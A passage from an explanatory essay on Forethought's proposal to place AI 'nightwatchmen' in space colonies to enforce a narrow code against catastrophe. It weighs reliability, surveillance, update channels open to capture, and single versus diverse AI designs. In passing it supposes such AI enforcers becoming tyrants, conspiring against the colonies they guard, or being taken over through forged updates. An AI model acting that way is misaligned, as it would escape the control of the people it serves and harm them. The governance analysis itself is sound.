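Within these limits, colonists could govern themselves however they liked.

The nightwatchmen could also enforce contracts between people who can't check on each other. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources to produce pleasure, as Andy wants, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the deal for two million years before he finds out. With a nightwatchman at each end, neither would have to trust the other. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for scientific research or for defence against aliens.

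The AI 2040 supplement discusses how markets and votes could decide which acts to forbid. It acknowledges that even torture and slavery are hard to define precisely, and that a superintelligent AI might have to think hard about their boundaries.

#### How reliable it would have to be

Forethought asks for 100% reliability, meaning that the expected number of failures over the whole future should be far below one. To keep that number to 0.01 across 100 billion star systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be at most one in ten trillion.

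This may be stricter than necessary, because a failed nightwatchman does harm only if somebody exploits the failure. If one nightwatchman in a million failed, and one society in a million would then cause a galaxy-wide disaster, the expected number of disasters would be 0.1. But the two chances are unlikely to be independent, because the societies that most want to break the code will also try hardest to disable their nightwatchmen.

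How closely a nightwatchman would have to monitor probe launches depends partly on how much energy they take. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes at 80% of the speed of light takes more energy than humanity now uses in a year, which would be hard to hide. Launching a one-tonne probe at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 2,000 times less energy. Forethought accepts that very slow probes, or probes that can't copy themselves, could safely travel without a nightwatchman, but nobody knows exactly where the threshold for danger lies.

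The first dangerous probe to leave would need a nightwatchman from the start, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with a rogue colony, or might be too weak to overpower it. The proposal therefore still requires an authority that can stop unauthorised launches from the solar system.

#### Forethought's own objections

Forethought calls the launch of the nightwatchmen a lock-in event. If the code forbids too much and is hard to change, it could end moral progress. If it forbids too little, rogue groups will find ways around it, and if it is too easy to change, they will rewrite it. Forethought recommends the delay to give people time to get the code right. It argues that its proposal may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent catastrophe, because the alternatives include giving up diversity altogether or letting a wise AI make every important decision.

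A bug could also affect every colony at once if all the nightwatchmen had the same design. Nobody could overpower the faulty nightwatchmen, because they would be built to prevent it.

The third objection concerns surveillance. A nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its system, and some people would consider this incompatible with freedom or privacy however well it worked. Forethought replies that the level of surveillance could vary with the danger. A few tax evaders would do little harm, but surveillance to prevent vacuum decay would have to be extremely thorough.

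Forethought says that nobody should trust any present government with such powers, because the same tools can find political dissidents. It hopes that future engineers will be able to prove that an AI enforces only a narrow code. If they can't, it would probably oppose the proposal. This condition is demanding because the proof would have to cover both whether the AI's software runs correctly and how the AI interprets terms such as "property" and "suffering" in societies that nobody has yet imagined.

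#### Updates and the final switch-off

Updates make the code reversible in principle, but distance limits who can take part in changing it. Olson's formula implies that, in an expansion at close to the speed of light, inhabitants of seven eighths of the final volume could never send a vote home. Only those in 1/27 of the volume could both vote and hear the result. Many of the others could still receive the new rules and would have to obey them. Within our galaxy everyone could vote, but a single round of voting might take more than 100,000 years.

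Forethought notes that distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages. It doesn't expect this to matter much for safety, because scientists will probably have discovered the main physical dangers before anyone leaves. That reasoning is less reassuring about moral mistakes, which people might recognise only after living under the code for a long time.

The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once every reachable system was settled and galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. On Ord's figures, our group of galaxies will be cut off from all others in about 150 billion years, more than ten times the present age of the universe. Forethought thinks most lives might come after that, in which case only a small fraction of people would need to live under surveillance. The fraction could be smaller still if civilisation lay dormant for billions of years first.

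After the switch-off, a disaster could still spread within a group of galaxies. Forethought also concedes that nothing would then stop a society from torturing its own inhabitants. The switch-off depends on the most powerful agent in each system giving up its power on time, although an AI built to do so might be more reliable than a human government.

### When a good authority and a bad one can use the same channel

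Anyone who can send a valid update can change the rules in every colony that receives it, whether to correct a mistake or to take control.

A simple calculation shows when the channel is worth having. Let e be the probability that the original code contains a serious mistake, f the probability that a good authority corrects it, and c the probability that a bad authority captures the channel. Suppose that capture is as harmful as the uncorrected mistake. Without a channel, things go badly with probability e. With one, they go badly with probability

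c + (1 − c) × e(1 − f).

The channel therefore helps only if

c < ef/(1 − e + ef).

If there is a 20% chance of a mistake and a 90% chance of correcting it, the channel is worth having as long as the risk of capture is below about 18%. If careful reflection reduced the chance of a mistake to 2%, the limit would fall to 1.8%. Thinking more about the code before launch therefore weakens the case for leaving it open to change.

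The risk of capture also grows for as long as the channel stays open. At 0.1% per century, the cumulative risk passes 18% after about 20,000 years, before a message could cross the galaxy. This favours accepting updates for a limited period, during which people would probably discover the worst mistakes, and then closing the channel, although anything they learned later could not be used to correct mistakes through it.

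Dividing the authority would help. Suppose five separate bodies each have a 10% chance of falling into bad hands, and an update needs the approval of three. The chance that bad authorities control the channel is then just under 1%. If the five bodies were honest but each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a necessary correction, the correction would still pass about 99% of the time. Both figures assume that the bodies fail independently, but a single conqueror of the solar system might capture all five at once.

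An arrangement might also protect some rules more strongly than others. Parrack suggests "softly" locking in definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that later generations could amend. Adding a tax by vote might then be easy, while changing the definition of tyranny would need much wider agreement.

### One design or many

Forethought considers building nightwatchmen to several very different designs, so that a single bug couldn't affect them all. But each added design raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of ten designs had one.

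| Number of designs, each guarding different systems | Chance that every design is flawed | Chance that at least one is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 10% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 63% |

The best number of nightwatchman designs depends on the main danger. Using several designs ensures that some colonies escape if the nightwatchmen become tyrants. A single well-tested design is safer if one unguarded colony could destroy everyone.

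Forethought calls this an inherent trade-off, but designers could reduce it by putting different designs in the same system. Suppose every colony had three nightwatchmen, one of each design, and any two could overrule the third. The arrangement would fail only if at least two designs were flawed, which has a probability of about 0.03%. That is better than a single design on both counts. The designs would have to be independent, though, and teams with the same training and theory of how to make AI safe might well make the same mistake. The nightwatchmen might also conspire against the colony, or disagree for too long in an emergency.

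### The arrangements compared

The table leaves out one failure that threatens every arrangement, which is that a group launches self-replicating probes before the rules are in force.

| Arrangement | What people could still reverse | Who could reverse it | Failure that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary rules and limits on early claims | Almost everything, until someone launches | Governments, at each renewal | A ban lapses and one group launches |
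| Allocation in stages | Shares that nobody has received yet | Whoever runs the later rounds | The group holding the remaining territory keeps it |
| Federation | Federal and local laws | Voters, courts and member worlds | One faction captures the federal government |
| Missions that bring resources home | The missions, and how people use what they bring back | The home government | One machine starts copying itself without permission |
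| Limits on resources | Any society's excess holdings | An enforcer or a coalition of neighbours | The enforcer goes bad, or a few societies pool their resources |
| The same AI program in every system | The program, wherever updates arrive | Whoever controls the updates | The program has a dangerous flaw |
| Virtual worlds | Almost anything inside them | Whoever controls the machines | The machines fail or come under bad control |
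| Inherited laws | Only what the laws allow people to amend | The central government, within signal range | The founders define obedience wrongly |
| Nightwatchmen | The code, but not the nightwatchmen's supremacy | Legitimate authorities, within signal range | One bug or forged update affects every nightwatchman |
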